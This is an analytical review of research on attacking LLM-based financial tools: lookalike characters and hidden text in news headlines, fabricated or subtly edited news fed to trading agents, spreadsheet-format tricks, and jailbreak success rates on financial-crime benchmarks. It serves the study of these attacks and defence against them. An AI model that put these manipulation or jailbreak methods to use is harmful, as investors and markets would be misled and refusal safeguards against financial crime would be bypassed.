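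The hidden-text results don't support the explanation. o3 Pro reversed on 86% of headlines, while GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, reversed on 45%, only slightly more than o3 and GPT-5. A token limit can't account for o3 Pro's result here, because a missing answer doesn't count as a reversal.

The paper lists a model called "4o-mini-high", but OpenAI had no model of that name. The researchers may have tested o4-mini-high, a small reasoning model set to reason for longer. If so, four of the ten models were reasoning models, and hidden text reversed their answers on 40%, 43%, 81% and 86% of headlines, compared with 45%, 46% and 86% for the three general models without reasoning. That would weaken the explanation further, because reasoning would have given no clear protection against hidden text.

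Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off is a better test, because nothing else changes. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on text containing keyboard errors. The model was about equally accurate on clean text in both modes, but the errors lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning on, 1.6 times the fall with reasoning off. This counts against any general rule that reasoning repairs damaged text, although the study tested typing errors rather than lookalike characters and its tasks were not financial. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models are more robust than others in some tests, but not consistently.

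Memory may be part of the explanation. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, put lookalike characters into mathematics homework to stop students from getting answers from chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini could often answer well-known textbook questions even with many characters replaced. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from one such question, the chatbots answered as if it were still there. They seemed to be filling the gaps from memory.

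The same tendency caused errors when a familiar question was changed. Alexander and colleagues changed "x" to "7x", using a lookalike character for the 7, and ChatGPT ignored the 7 and answered the question about "x". In a headline about search engines and an antitrust case, the context helps a model recognize a garbled name as "Google". A profit figure has no such clues around it, so lookalike digits might mislead even models that can recover a company's name. Rizvani and colleagues altered only names, so they did not test this.

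### Hidden bad news that seems to make headlines better

The reversal rates and the sentiment shifts in the table are hard to reconcile. The prompt specifies a score of +1, 0 or −1, so a change from positive to negative is a shift of −2. GPT-5's reversal rate is 43%. If all those reversals had been from positive to negative, its average shift would have been −0.86, but the paper reports −0.10.

Let d be the share of headlines that changed from positive to negative and u the share that changed from negative to positive. Ignoring moves to and from neutral, GPT-5's figures require

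d + u = 0.43 and 2u − 2d = −0.10

so d = 0.24 and u = 0.19. The phrase "losses and layoffs" would have turned 19% of the headlines from bad news into good. For FinGPT, the same calculation gives 50% turning negative and 34% turning positive. Of the ten models, only FinBERT and o3 have figures that roughly fit a phrase that always pushes sentiment down.

Many of the reversals may have had causes other than the phrase's meaning. The web code around the phrase could have confused some models. The prompt also asked for scores for a numbered list of headlines, so a model that skipped a line or misnumbered its answers would have matched scores to the wrong headlines. Hiding a harmless phrase in the same code would show how many answers change for such reasons, but the paper reports no such control. Without one, the reversal rates aren't a reliable basis for ranking the models.

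It is also debatable whether counting the hidden phrase is a mistake by the model. The sentiment prompt states that the text may contain web code, but it doesn't include an instruction to ignore text that a browser wouldn't display. FinBERT can't follow instructions and processes the phrase as part of the sentence. Removing invisible text before it reaches the model avoids relying on the model to ignore it.

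Checking the models' confidence would not have caught the errors. After the attack, o3's average confidence rose by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and FinBERT's did not change.

### From misread headlines to lost returns

The next table shows the effect on the simulated fund. The mean is the average absolute change in the 14-month return, in percentage points. The exception is FinBERT's 3.2 for hidden text, where gains offset losses in the average.

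| Model | Lookalikes: days affected | Mean change | Worst change | Hidden text: days affected | Mean change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 100% | 4.5 | −17.7 | 77.3% | 3.2 | −17.7 |
| FinGPT | 80.4% | 4.0 | −16.0 | 81.2% | 4.1 | −16.3 |
| FinLLaMA | 79.7% | 3.9 | −16.0 | 80.6% | 4.0 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.2% | 3.8 | −15.0 | 80.3% | 3.9 | −15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.3% | 3.5 | −13.5 | 76.1% | 3.6 | −14.0 |
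| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 2.6 | −10.0 | 60.4% | 2.7 | −10.8 |
| "4o-mini-high" | 58.7% | 2.6 | −10.0 | 61.0% | 2.8 | −11.2 |
| o3 Pro | 48.6% | 2.2 | −8.0 | 51.2% | 2.4 | −8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 2.0 | −7.0 | 46.8% | 2.1 | −7.6 |
| o3 | 8.3% | 0.5 | −2.0 | 9.1% | 0.7 | −2.4 |

Both attacks hurt the fund using FinBERT most when they altered the headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, which cut its return from 19.2% to about 1.5%. Using lookalikes in Nvidia's name one day later accidentally raised the return by 4.6 percentage points. On average, the lookalike attack reduced the return by 3.7 points, or about $37,000, and hidden text reduced it by 3.2 points. The fund still made a profit on average, so its owners might never suspect an attack.

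For nine of the ten models, the share of days affected by lookalikes equals the recognition loss to one decimal place. GPT-4o, for example, lost 58.93 points of recognition and had 58.9% of its days affected. The two figures should differ, because one counts headlines and the other counts days. A day can have several headlines, and losing one doesn't necessarily change a trade. Nine matches can't be a coincidence, so the researchers probably calculated the days affected from the recognition losses instead of observing them in the simulations.

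The changes in return may not be independent either. Multiplying FinBERT's mean change of 4.46 points by another model's share of days affected gives that model's published mean to one decimal place for GPT-5, o3 Pro, GPT-4o and "4o-mini-high", and comes close for the others. The ranking by lost returns therefore adds little to the ranking by recognition.

With hidden text, the share of days affected doesn't follow the reversal rates. o3 reversed on 40% of headlines, but only 9.1% of its days were affected. GPT-4o mini reversed about half as often as o3 Pro, yet 76% of its days were affected, against 51% for o3 Pro. For every model except FinBERT, the share of days affected by hidden text is 0.8 to 2.6 points above the share affected by lookalikes. Hidden text doesn't alter company names, so there is no obvious reason for its effects to follow the losses in name recognition. FinBERT's 77.3%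 is the share of simulations in which the return fell, not the share of days affected.

The size of the average loss is also surprising. Adding FinBERT's sentiment scores to the price forecasts raised the return by 11.3 points across ten stocks over the 14-month simulation. The lookalike attack removes one stock's headlines on one day, yet it lowers the return by an average of 3.7 points, about a third of that gain.

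Rizvani and colleagues attribute this to a cascade, in which one changed trade alters the cash available for other stocks, which affects later trades. The scale of the inputs may also contribute. A forecast price rise of 2% enters the trading formula as 0.02, while a day of hidden text moved Nvidia's smoothed sentiment by 0.20, so sentiment outweighs the forecast unless the formula gives it a very small weight. The paper doesn't give the weights.

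A cascade explains why the changes are large but not why most are losses, since random disturbances to later trades should help about as often as they hurt. In the lookalike simulations with FinBERT, losses contributed 4.1 points to the average change and gains only 0.4. The information in the lost headlines may explain part of this difference. But the researchers compared every simulation with the same unattacked run, and if that run was lucky, almost any change would have looked harmful. Rerunning the unattacked system with random headlines deleted or a little noise added to the scores would show how much of the loss comes from luck.

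This also weakens the paper's statistical test, which found o3 significantly more robust than the other models. The test normally assumes independent observations, but the simulations share the same prices and, for each model, the same unattacked run. Still, o3's advantage in recognition is large enough to be convincing without the test. The section on costs covers how often attacks would have to happen before that advantage outweighed FinLLaMA's higher normal return.

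### Tests on newer systems

No one seems to have published a replication with newer models. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing language models, lists the attack in its catalogue of vulnerabilities, which doesn't count as a replication. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) cites the experiment but tests false news that readers can see.

The nearest test of current systems uses office documents. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examines ten programs that extract text from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files for language models. Li found 19 places in the files where at least one program extracted text that a human wouldn't see, and 12 where at least one missed text that a human would see. Li then built five attacks from such differences and tried them on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents. Every system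 was misled by at least one attack, and Gemini was misled by all five.

One attack directly relevant to finance uses a standard Excel number format that lets accountants show figures in thousands. A human reviewer sees a budget of $1,000, but the cell stores 1,000,000, and the language model receives that value. The attack misled every chat assistant and all but one of the coding agents at least 90% of the time. The file contains no hidden text or instructions, so a filter that looks for either would miss the attack.

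These systems still failed, even though they run on much newer models than those in the headline experiment. The model has little chance of noticing the discrepancy if the extraction program gives it only the stored number. Li didn't test finance-tuned models, but the same program would give them the same wrong number.

### Cleaning the text first

Rizvani and colleagues built a filter that changes Cyrillic lookalikes back into Latin letters before a model reads the headline. It stopped all their lookalike attacks and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. The test was easy because the filter reversed the attack's own list of substitutions.

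An attacker could choose characters that aren't on the list, such as the vertical bar that replaces the "l" in "Goog|e". Changing every bar into an "l" would damage genuine headlines, such as one in the researchers' data that uses a bar to separate "J.P. Morgan" from "Software". Another approach, flagging words that mix two alphabets, would catch the altered "Nvidia" but not ExxonMobil's stock symbol, XOM, which can be written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

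The paper points out that common text-extraction tools don't normalise Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. Normalising converts different encodings of the same character into one form, but it wouldn't stop this attack because it leaves the Latin and Cyrillic "A" as separate letters. A filter needs a list of confusable characters, which the Unicode Consortium publishes.

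A fund can also look for the attack's side effects. News vendors let customers search for headlines by company, so a fund usually has some indication of which company a headline concerns before a model reads it. If a search for Nvidia returns nine headlines and the model recognises Nvidia in none of them, something is probably wrong. The vendor's matches are good enough to trigger a warning but too imprecise to replace the model. For example, one headline about Nvidia's shares also appeared under Microsoft because the article mentioned both.

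Hidden text needs a different filter, and the researchers didn't test one. Some standard tools drop text that the web code marks as not displayed, but keep text with a font size of zero. An attacker can also hide text by making it almost the same colour as the background. A fund could run text recognition on a screenshot of the page, which would leave out anything invisible, but the paper cites research that found this unreliable too.

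Flagging all hidden text would produce many false alarms. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that most hidden text on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, consists of harmless notes, disabled text and markers for software tools. But Search Engine Journal reports that a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion in July 2026 that contained instructions to AI models in tiny white type. Deleting hidden text from a headline is safer than judging whether it is harmful, since human readers couldn't see it anyway.

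Li's defence, Prism, follows the same principle. It uses the rules of the file format to work out what a human would see, and passes only that to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules don't settle a case, Prism uses a slower process that displays the document in several programs and compares the results.

### Who would have to do the cleaning

Common software doesn't fully remove hidden text or correct lookalike characters by default. In mid-2025, Rizvani and colleagues checked four tools for extracting text from web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, newspaper3k removed some of it, and none of the four corrected lookalikes. Two trading platforms, QuantConnect and OpenBB, also lacked adequate filters. The researchers count Backtrader, the program that ran their simulation, as vulnerable too, although it leaves news handling to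 the user's code. They notified the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

This check covers default settings, and a fund can add its own filters. Many funds may not extract headlines from web pages. In the researchers' survey of 27 practitioners, who could choose more than one answer, 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news their industry uses, and 10 named in-house teams. The researchers don't know whether the providers remove lookalike characters or hidden text, and they consider tampering inside a provider unlikely.

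The 27 respondents came mostly from asset managers and hedge funds, and about half were quantitative researchers. Nine used or planned to use language models to score news sentiment, and 13 mentioned research summaries. Asked whether manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, 15 called it somewhat realistic, 9 very realistic and 2 not realistic. But the question covered any "manipulated or malicious financial news", including ordinary false reports, so the answers don't show that practitioners expect invisible changes to headlines.

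Because so many firms buy their news, some of Rizvani and colleagues' recommendations are for vendors. They want vendors to disclose how they clean text, record where and when they obtained each headline, and keep both the underlying code and the version a reader would see. An investigator could then compare the two to find the point at which someone altered the text.

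## False news fed to trading agents

Removing hidden text and lookalike letters does not protect a trading agent from a headline that is visible, correctly spelled and false. The agent understands the report but acts on it without checking whether it is true, as people sometimes do. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 index of US shares lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount.

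### Copied tweets with one word changed

An early attack on trading models added posts that the models would misread, rather than false news. Twitter users can't edit other people's tweets but can quote them, so the attack in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) copies a real tweet about a stock, replaces one word with a near-synonym and adds the copy to the day's tweets. In the paper's example, a tweet about the mining company BHP had details of a planned split being "filled in" on Tuesday. Adding a copy with "exercised in" changed the predicted price movement from up to down. The attacker needs white-box access because the program uses the model's gradients to choose the tweet, the word and the synonym.

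The three targets, Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, were neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a stock would rise or fall the next day. The attack reversed 12–20% of their correct predictions, while randomly chosen changes reversed about 5–12%. An ordinary user can't replace the original tweet, though doing so worked much better than adding a copy.

In a simulation over about two years, the attack cost a $10,000 fund using Stocknet an extra $3,200. The fund seems to have ended with 43% of its starting value instead of 75%, so it would have lost money even without the attack. The researchers attacked only predictions that would otherwise have been correct. If they also did so in the simulation, the attacker would have needed to know the next day's prices, and the extra loss is an overestimate.

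### One false item in the day's news

Wang and Saxena's attacker also adds a post, but the post contains invented news and the attacker needs no access to the model. Their GPT-4o-mini agent leans towards buying a stock when its price is above its recent averages and towards selling when it is below them. The agent can hold only one stock at a time. The main test used 25 false news items, five for each of five techniques, on 15 US stocks with ten runs each.

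| Technique | What the false item contains | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A concrete event, such as the chief executive's arrest | 79% |
| False signals | Invented readings of technical indicators | 65% |
| False agreement | Several invented sources with the same view | 62% |
| Selective evidence | A few facts, with a request to consider only those | 53% |
| Mood | A vague claim that opinion has turned | 51% |

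On average, false news changed 62% of the agent's decisions. Planted instructions, such as one telling the agent to ignore its earlier orders, changed only 14%. Without an attack, the agent's decisions did not change in 150 repeated runs. The researchers did not test adding a harmless item, so some of the 62% may come from adding any text at all.

Two false news items, one about the chief executive's arrest and one about the finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. The agent owned no shares in ten of these stocks and would normally have chosen "hold", so most of the changed decisions on those ten were probably orders to sell shares it didn't have. Its prompt allows it to sell only to close an existing position. These orders count as successful attacks, but a broker that doesn't allow short selling would reject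 them.

Another 37 items imitated particular kinds of events, and the researchers reported results for 22 of them. False regulatory news changed 67% of decisions, while vague market narratives changed 26%. When a decision changed, it moved in the attacker's intended direction 87% of the time.

Removing either the source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest report cut its success from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. This suggests that the agent responds to signs of credibility, but the test used one stock and five runs per wording. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found no comparable effect when small general models estimated the probability of events from news. Fabricated articles shifted the estimates by the same amount whether their labels named a major news agency or an obscure website.

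Adding ordinary news doesn't stop a false report from working. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines for three stocks, and the attack still worked every time. None of those headlines contradicted the false report, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would do if the company issued a denial.

### GPT-5 against two older models

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest attacks on three general models, using five stocks and running each combination three times. Two of the five attacks were false facts, so the false-facts row counts twice in the mean.

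| Attack (runs per model) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (30) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Mood (15) | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| False signals (15) | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| False agreement (15) | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Mean (75) | 65.3% | 44.0% | 45.0% |

GPT-5, the only reasoning model of the three, was no more robust than GPT-4o on average. The two also reversed nearly the same share of their answers in the hidden-text experiment (43% and 45%). GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o against false facts and worse against false signals. But the difference between 60% and 0% is 9 runs out of 15 compared with none. Those runs cover only five stocks, and the three runs on each stock are not independent evidence.

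GPT-5's lower rate for false facts may reflect its lack of shares in some of the stocks rather than greater scepticism. The false facts never changed its decisions on Apple and Microsoft, where it owned no shares and would normally have chosen to hold. An agent that believed the report of an arrest would also hold if it had no shares to sell. On the other three stocks, the attack succeeded in 33–100% of runs, or about 72% overall.

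The 60% for false signals is also hard to interpret, because some of the changes may be random variation in the number of shares ordered. If the invented indicators pointed towards buying, as in the paper's example, they could turn "hold" into "buy" on Apple and Microsoft in at most six runs. At least three of the nine changes must have occurred on the other stocks, where GPT-5 apparently already favoured buying. Those may have been changes in the number of shares, which count as successes in the main experiment. GPT-5's output always has some randomness, and the paper doesn't report how often its orders vary without an attack.

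The replay also labelled the false items as adversarial. A separate test compared this with placing an unlabelled item at the top of the news. It used 12 strong attacks on three stocks and counted only changes between buy, sell and hold as successes. Without the label, the success rate rose from 0% to 46% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 34% to 60% for GPT-4o-mini. It stayed at about 70% for GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could therefore partly reflect how they respond to the label.

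### Forced trades that sometimes make money

Wang and Saxena also ran the GPT-4o-mini agent on six stocks over two months, starting with $20,000, half of it borrowed. A single false news item made almost no difference. On average, it raised the final value by $30 if the news was good and $125 if it was bad.

Repeating the attack every day had larger effects, but they weren't always harmful. False good news raised the final value by an average of $1,309, mostly because of a $4,904 gain on the chipmaker Micron, while the agent trading Apple lost $698. False bad news lowered it by an average of $309, with results ranging from a loss of $799 to a gain of $353. False good news also made the portfolio riskier, increasing its largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

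An attacker can control a trade but not what the market does next, so a changed decision may not cause a loss. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a team of agents based on GPT-4.1. Replacing one news article in ten with a fabricated one moved about a fifth of decisions to the action the attacker wanted, but the average effect of an attempt on a $100,000 portfolio was a gain of $4.

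### Small edits to real news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; not the ChameleonAttack team) edits real articles instead of inventing events. It makes a small change to an article, such as altering a figure, giving a different cause for a price movement, or replacing revenue with profit. One model checks that the result is still close to the original, and another estimates how easily it could be recognised as false. If the falsehood is too obvious, the program rewrites the article in an academic or journalistic style.

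The program also learns which edits work. It chooses an edit type s with probability

P(s) = (1 + αh_s) / Σ(1 + αh), summed over all edit types

where h_s is the number of times that type has changed the agent's decision, and α sets how strongly past success counts. With α = 1, a type that has worked three times is four times as likely to be chosen as one that has never worked.

Besides feeding the agent false news, AutoRedTrader can add an instruction to the agent's own prompt that encourages a bias, such as overconfidence or following the crowd. An attacker who can only publish articles couldn't do this.

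The attack targeted an agent that kept a memory of past news and trades and traded Bitcoin for 60 days in March and April 2023. The paper doesn't name the language model behind the agent. The researchers measured the share of false articles among those the agent retrieved, and the share of its decisions that differed from those in a run without false news.

| Attack | Retrieved articles that were false | Decisions changed | Return |
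|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | +23.5% |
| LIFE | 73% | 15.0% | +39.9% |
| Pliny | 35% | 16.7% | +52.7% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 44% | 21.7% | +44.2% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 26.7% | +22.3% |

The other three attacks are general methods that the researchers adapted to financial news. AutoRedTrader changed 16 of the 60 decisions, only three more than AutoRedTeamer. Without the biased instructions it still changed 14, so most of its effect didn't depend on access to the prompt. The return fell by just 1.2 percentage points, and the other attacks raised it considerably. The researchers don't report how much the agent's decisions vary between runs without false news, so small differences between the attacks mean little.

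### The missing finance-tuned agent

Neither *Fake News, Real Crashes* nor *AutoRedTrader* reports results for a finance-tuned model. Wang and Saxena tested six general models, and *AutoRedTrader* used only one model, which it doesn't name, so its results can't support a comparison. It is therefore unknown whether finance tuning makes an agent more or less likely to be misled by false news.

FinBERT is a classifier, so it couldn't write these agents' orders. A fair test of finance tuning would run the same agent on a generative finance-tuned model, such as FinGPT, and on the Llama 2 model it was tuned from. It would also need true reports written in the same style as the false ones. If the finance-tuned model reacted more strongly than Llama 2 to both true and false reports, it would have learned how such events affect prices but not how to recognise a doubtful report.

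### Agents that barely trade

An agent that never trades can't lose money to false news, so its attack success rate is zero. Wang and Saxena report less extreme cases. When they told the agent to trade only with high confidence, the attack success rate fell from 70% to 28%, and to 0% on the three stocks where it would have held anyway. The rate was also 0% when the agent already owned the stock, because it would have sold even without the false news.

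*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of apparent robustness in a test with manipulated cryptocurrency prices instead of false news. The study scored 13 models from 0 to 100 on returns, risk and the share of winning trades, first with real prices and then with three kinds of manipulation. Eight models scored about 33 every time.

| Model | Real prices | Random noise | False breakouts | False trading signals |
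|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight stable models | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Yuan and colleagues think the eight stable models hardly traded, or bought once and held. They don't report the number of trades, but this would plausibly explain why models of very different sizes scored so similarly. One of the eight, a version of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, scored almost the same as the version without it.

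Gemma, an open general model from Google, scored higher than all eight stable models in every condition. This includes random noise, which cut its score by 28 points and made it look the least robust. GPT-5.2's scores were steady and well above 33, so stability doesn't require inactivity. Each model had only one run on six trading tasks, so small differences are unreliable. Reporting the number of trades, and how often the agent acts on true news, would help distinguish caution from inactivity.

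### Checking sources and comparing reports

A filter that uses only a report's text can't reliably tell true news from false, because a false report can use exactly the same words as a true one. Researchers have therefore tried checking who published a report or comparing it with other information.

Lu and Zhang tested both approaches on a small general model that used news to forecast events. With no defence, five fabricated articles moved 74% of the forecasts they targeted across the 50% line. The clean error below is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1) without an attack. It was 0.250 with no defence.

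| Defence | Forecasts moved | Forecasts moved after the attacker adapts | Cost on true news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the 2,000 most common publishers | 14% | 77%, by copying an accepted publisher's name | None: clean error 0.248 |
| Forecast from each article separately, then take the median | 18% with one false article | 52%, by publishing five | None: clean error 0.222 |
| Reject text that a language model finds too predictable | All false articles removed | 67%, by generating more varied text | 5% of genuine articles rejected |

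Even without an attack, 12–13% of forecasts crossed the line between runs. Compared with that baseline, the first two defences worked almost perfectly until the attacker adapted. A publisher list might work for a fund that receives authenticated feeds directly, since an attacker couldn't get past it just by copying a publisher's name. Taking the median fails once most of the articles are false. The errors measured without an attack are combined across all questions, so they don't show whether a publisher list would miss an important story that a small outlet reported first.

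Trading agents can also compare information by dividing the work among several models. Wang and Saxena tested three such teams on eight stocks. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against a single agent and 74% against a team that debated the news, but only 9% when three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader. They put this last design's false-positive rate at about 0%, because it traded on ordinary news as often as the single agent did. However, both traded on only one stock in eight. The ordinary news also included no true report of a chief executive's arrest, so the team may ignore such reports even when they are true.

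Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Contagion on the Trading Floor* that teams of agents reduced the damage. They used GPT-4o-mini to trade Apple shares for one month and made 30% of the social-media posts it read falsely negative. The return fell by 5.6 percentage points for a single agent, 3.2 for three analysts with one coordinator, and 1.4 with two coordinators. They didn't test whether the teams also responded less to true bad news.

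Majority voting was vulnerable mainly to false good news in another test by Na and colleagues. Three analysts, all running on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, studied prices, social media and news respectively, then voted. The researchers again replaced one article in ten with a false one. News meant to cause a sale succeeded on 0.7% of the days when the team would otherwise not have sold. News meant to cause a purchase succeeded on 44% of the days when the team would otherwise not have bought. One of the other two analysts had often already voted to buy, so the deceived analyst's vote made a majority. Without an attack, the team beat simply holding the shares by 12.3 percentage points over three months. False good news cut that lead to 0.3 points.

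Past prices can also serve as a check on false news. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent price movements and what had followed similar periods, AutoRedTrader changed 11 of the 60 decisions, compared with 16 without the summary. They don't report how the summary affected decisions when all the news was true. An agent that gives less weight to news that conflicts with recent prices could overlook news that is surprising but true.

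Wang and Saxena also suggest limiting how much an agent can trade on an unconfirmed report. This would reduce the loss from a false report without requiring the agent to recognise that the report is false, but it would also reduce the gain from trading early on a true one. They haven't measured either effect.

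## Requests for help with financial crime: XuanYuan and general models

*FinSafetyBench* measures how often chat models comply with requests they should refuse, such as requests for help laundering money, and suggests that financial training may make models more likely to refuse. In English, the finance-tuned model XuanYuan complied with disguised requests less often than four of the five general models. But it complied with undisguised requests far more often than any of them, which makes the suggestion doubtful.

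### Requests from court judgments and ethics exams

The benchmark has 1,881 requests, each in Chinese and English. The researchers built 1,201 of them from Chinese court judgments and mock exam questions for the CFA, a qualification for investment professionals. Language models summarised each case and rewrote it as a request from someone who wants to do the same thing. Three graduate students in finance, who had all passed the second level of the CFA exam, checked the results. The other 680 requests came from three public collections.

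Eleven of the 14 categories are crimes: market manipulation, bribery, insider trading, misappropriation of funds, fraud, tax evasion, forgery, money laundering, misrepresentation, false invoicing and cybercrime. The other three are breaches of professional ethics, namely harming customers, harming an employer, and lacking independence and objectivity.

The researchers kept a request only if Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models they later tested, consistently refused it. This selection is why Qwen2.5 refused almost every undisguised request, and it probably also favors general models with similar safety training.

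An answer counted as harmful only if the judge model, Qwen3-32B, gave it 10 out of 10 for compliance. In a sample, these verdicts matched human verdicts 93.6% of the time. The threshold excludes answers that describe illegal steps but add a warning, because these usually score 8 or 9. For one of the attacks in Chinese, 6.6% of XuanYuan's answers scored 8 or 9, a larger share than for any other model.

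### XuanYuan with and without an attack

The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the undisguised requests and then averaged over three attacks (PAIR, ReNeLLM and FlipAttack).

| Model | Crimes, English | Crimes, Chinese | Ethics, English | Ethics, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.3 → 32.3 | 0.8 → 52.7 | 0.5 → 40.6 | 0.8 → 42.6 |
| XuanYuan 13B | 34.8 → 57.5 | 18.8 → 69.6 | 3.7 → 45.1 | 13.6 → 48.5 |
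| InternLM3 8B | 0.3 → 72.2 | 0.1 → 65.0 | 0.5 → 49.4 | 0.8 → 46.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.4 → 72.3 | 2.2 → 87.0 | 2.7 → 56.9 | 2.1 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.1 → 88.2 | 0.1 → 80.7 | 0.3 → 72.0 | 0.0 → 65.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 → 93.6 | 2.9 → 91.5 | 2.4 → 79.0 | 4.3 → 70.9 |

LLaMA-3 resisted the attacks best in all four columns, and InternLM3 also did better than XuanYuan in Chinese. The paper nevertheless describes XuanYuan as more robust than general models.

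XuanYuan's results without an attack are a bigger problem, because it fully answered 34.8% of the undisguised English requests for help with crime, while no general model answered more than 2%. Even under attack, LLaMA-3 answered a smaller share (32.3%).

Most of XuanYuan's advantage in English comes from FlipAttack, which succeeded on only 6.5% of the crime requests, compared with 34.8% when the requests were not disguised. According to the paper, XuanYuan followed the attack's surface instructions and missed the harmful request behind them. If this confusion led to an irrelevant answer, the judge gave it the same lowest score as a refusal.

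Without FlipAttack, the average attack success rate against XuanYuan rises to 83% for English crimes, close to the rates for Qwen2.5 (86%) and InternLM3 (88%). In Chinese it becomes 82%, higher than for Qwen2.5 (75%) and InternLM3 (79%). A real attacker would choose the method that works best on the target. For English crimes, the most effective attack on each model succeeded 90% of the time against XuanYuan, 91–95% against four of the general models and 35% against LLaMA-3.

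On crime requests, only three of the six models were more vulnerable in Chinese than in English, despite the abstract's general claim that models are more vulnerable in Chinese. Averaged over all six, the attacks succeeded on 74% of crime requests in Chinese and 69% in English. For ethics, the averages in the two languages were almost the same.

The attacks worked best on requests about false invoicing and misappropriation of funds. Across the 11 crimes, their average success rate against XuanYuan ranged from 45% (forgery) to 64% (misappropriation) in English, and from 53% (misrepresentation) to 80% (bribery) in Chinese. For the three ethics categories, the rates were 41–51% in English and 43–51% in Chinese.

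Most models complied more often with crime requests than with ethics requests. The paper suggests that the models learned how to commit financial crimes from court judgments and regulators' reports, which describe the steps in detail. That doesn't explain the opposite pattern in GPT-5.1 and in LLaMA-3's English results. The researchers tested GPT-5.1 with PAIR on 25 requests per category, and the attack succeeded on 35% of crime requests and 67% of ethics requests. These two models' safety training may cover obvious crimes better than conflicts of interest.

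### Can financial training take the credit?

XuanYuan was trained on financial text, but it also differs from the general models in size, developer and safety training, so its results alone can't show which of these differences mattered. The paper attributes LLaMA-3's low rates to safety training. A direct test would compare how often the same chat model refuses these requests before and after financial training.

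Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which gives a reason to expect the same from fine-tuning on financial text. Their 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, is also the source of one of the benchmark's public collections. Further training changes the weights that refusals depend on, and a set of financial questions and answers may contain no examples of refusal to help preserve the behaviour.

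Newer results mostly agree. In *FinTrust*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 1,000 undisguised requests for help with ten kinds of financial crime. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance), the three finance-tuned models averaged 1.22 to 1.50 and the eight general ones 1.00 to 1.12. The differences are small. An average of 1.22 could mean that a model fully answered about 2% of the requests and refused the rest.

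The model that scored 1.22 is a newer XuanYuan with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1. Under one optimised attack it averaged 5.75, better than every model except OpenAI's o4-mini. Two quite different versions of XuanYuan therefore did worse than general models on undisguised requests but better than most of them under a particular attack. The other two finance-tuned models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, scored 7.6 and 7.3 under the same attack as the newer XuanYuan, within the range of the general models, so XuanYuan's resistance doesn't seem to be a general effect of financial training.

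The gap was much larger for privacy. When the instructions mentioned that a stranger was asking for a client's details, the finance-tuned models revealed those details 93–100% of the time, compared with 12–77% for the general models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to abilities lost during fine-tuning. The small size of Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 may be part of the reason, but the 70-billion-parameter XuanYuan also revealed the details 93% of the time. The researchers didn't test the models that the finance-tuned ones were built from, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison either.

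*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 800 prompts designed to make them break financial rules. The five finance-tuned models averaged 63 out of 100 for safe responses, and the 17 general models averaged 77. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests that violate the CFA code of ethics. Among the finance-tuned models, FS-LLaMA often complied, while AdaptLLM-Finance was safer.

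Some evidence supports the narrower claim that telling a model which financial acts are forbidden helps it refuse. *FinSafetyBench* tests instructions that list all 14 categories. For Chinese-language requests involving crimes, these instructions reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5 from 82% to 48%, while a general reminder to behave responsibly reduced it only to 61%. Against GLM-4, the list reduced the rate from 90% to 72%, and the reminder only to 88%. Information about the rules may therefore help a model refuse, provided that something also directs the model to apply them.

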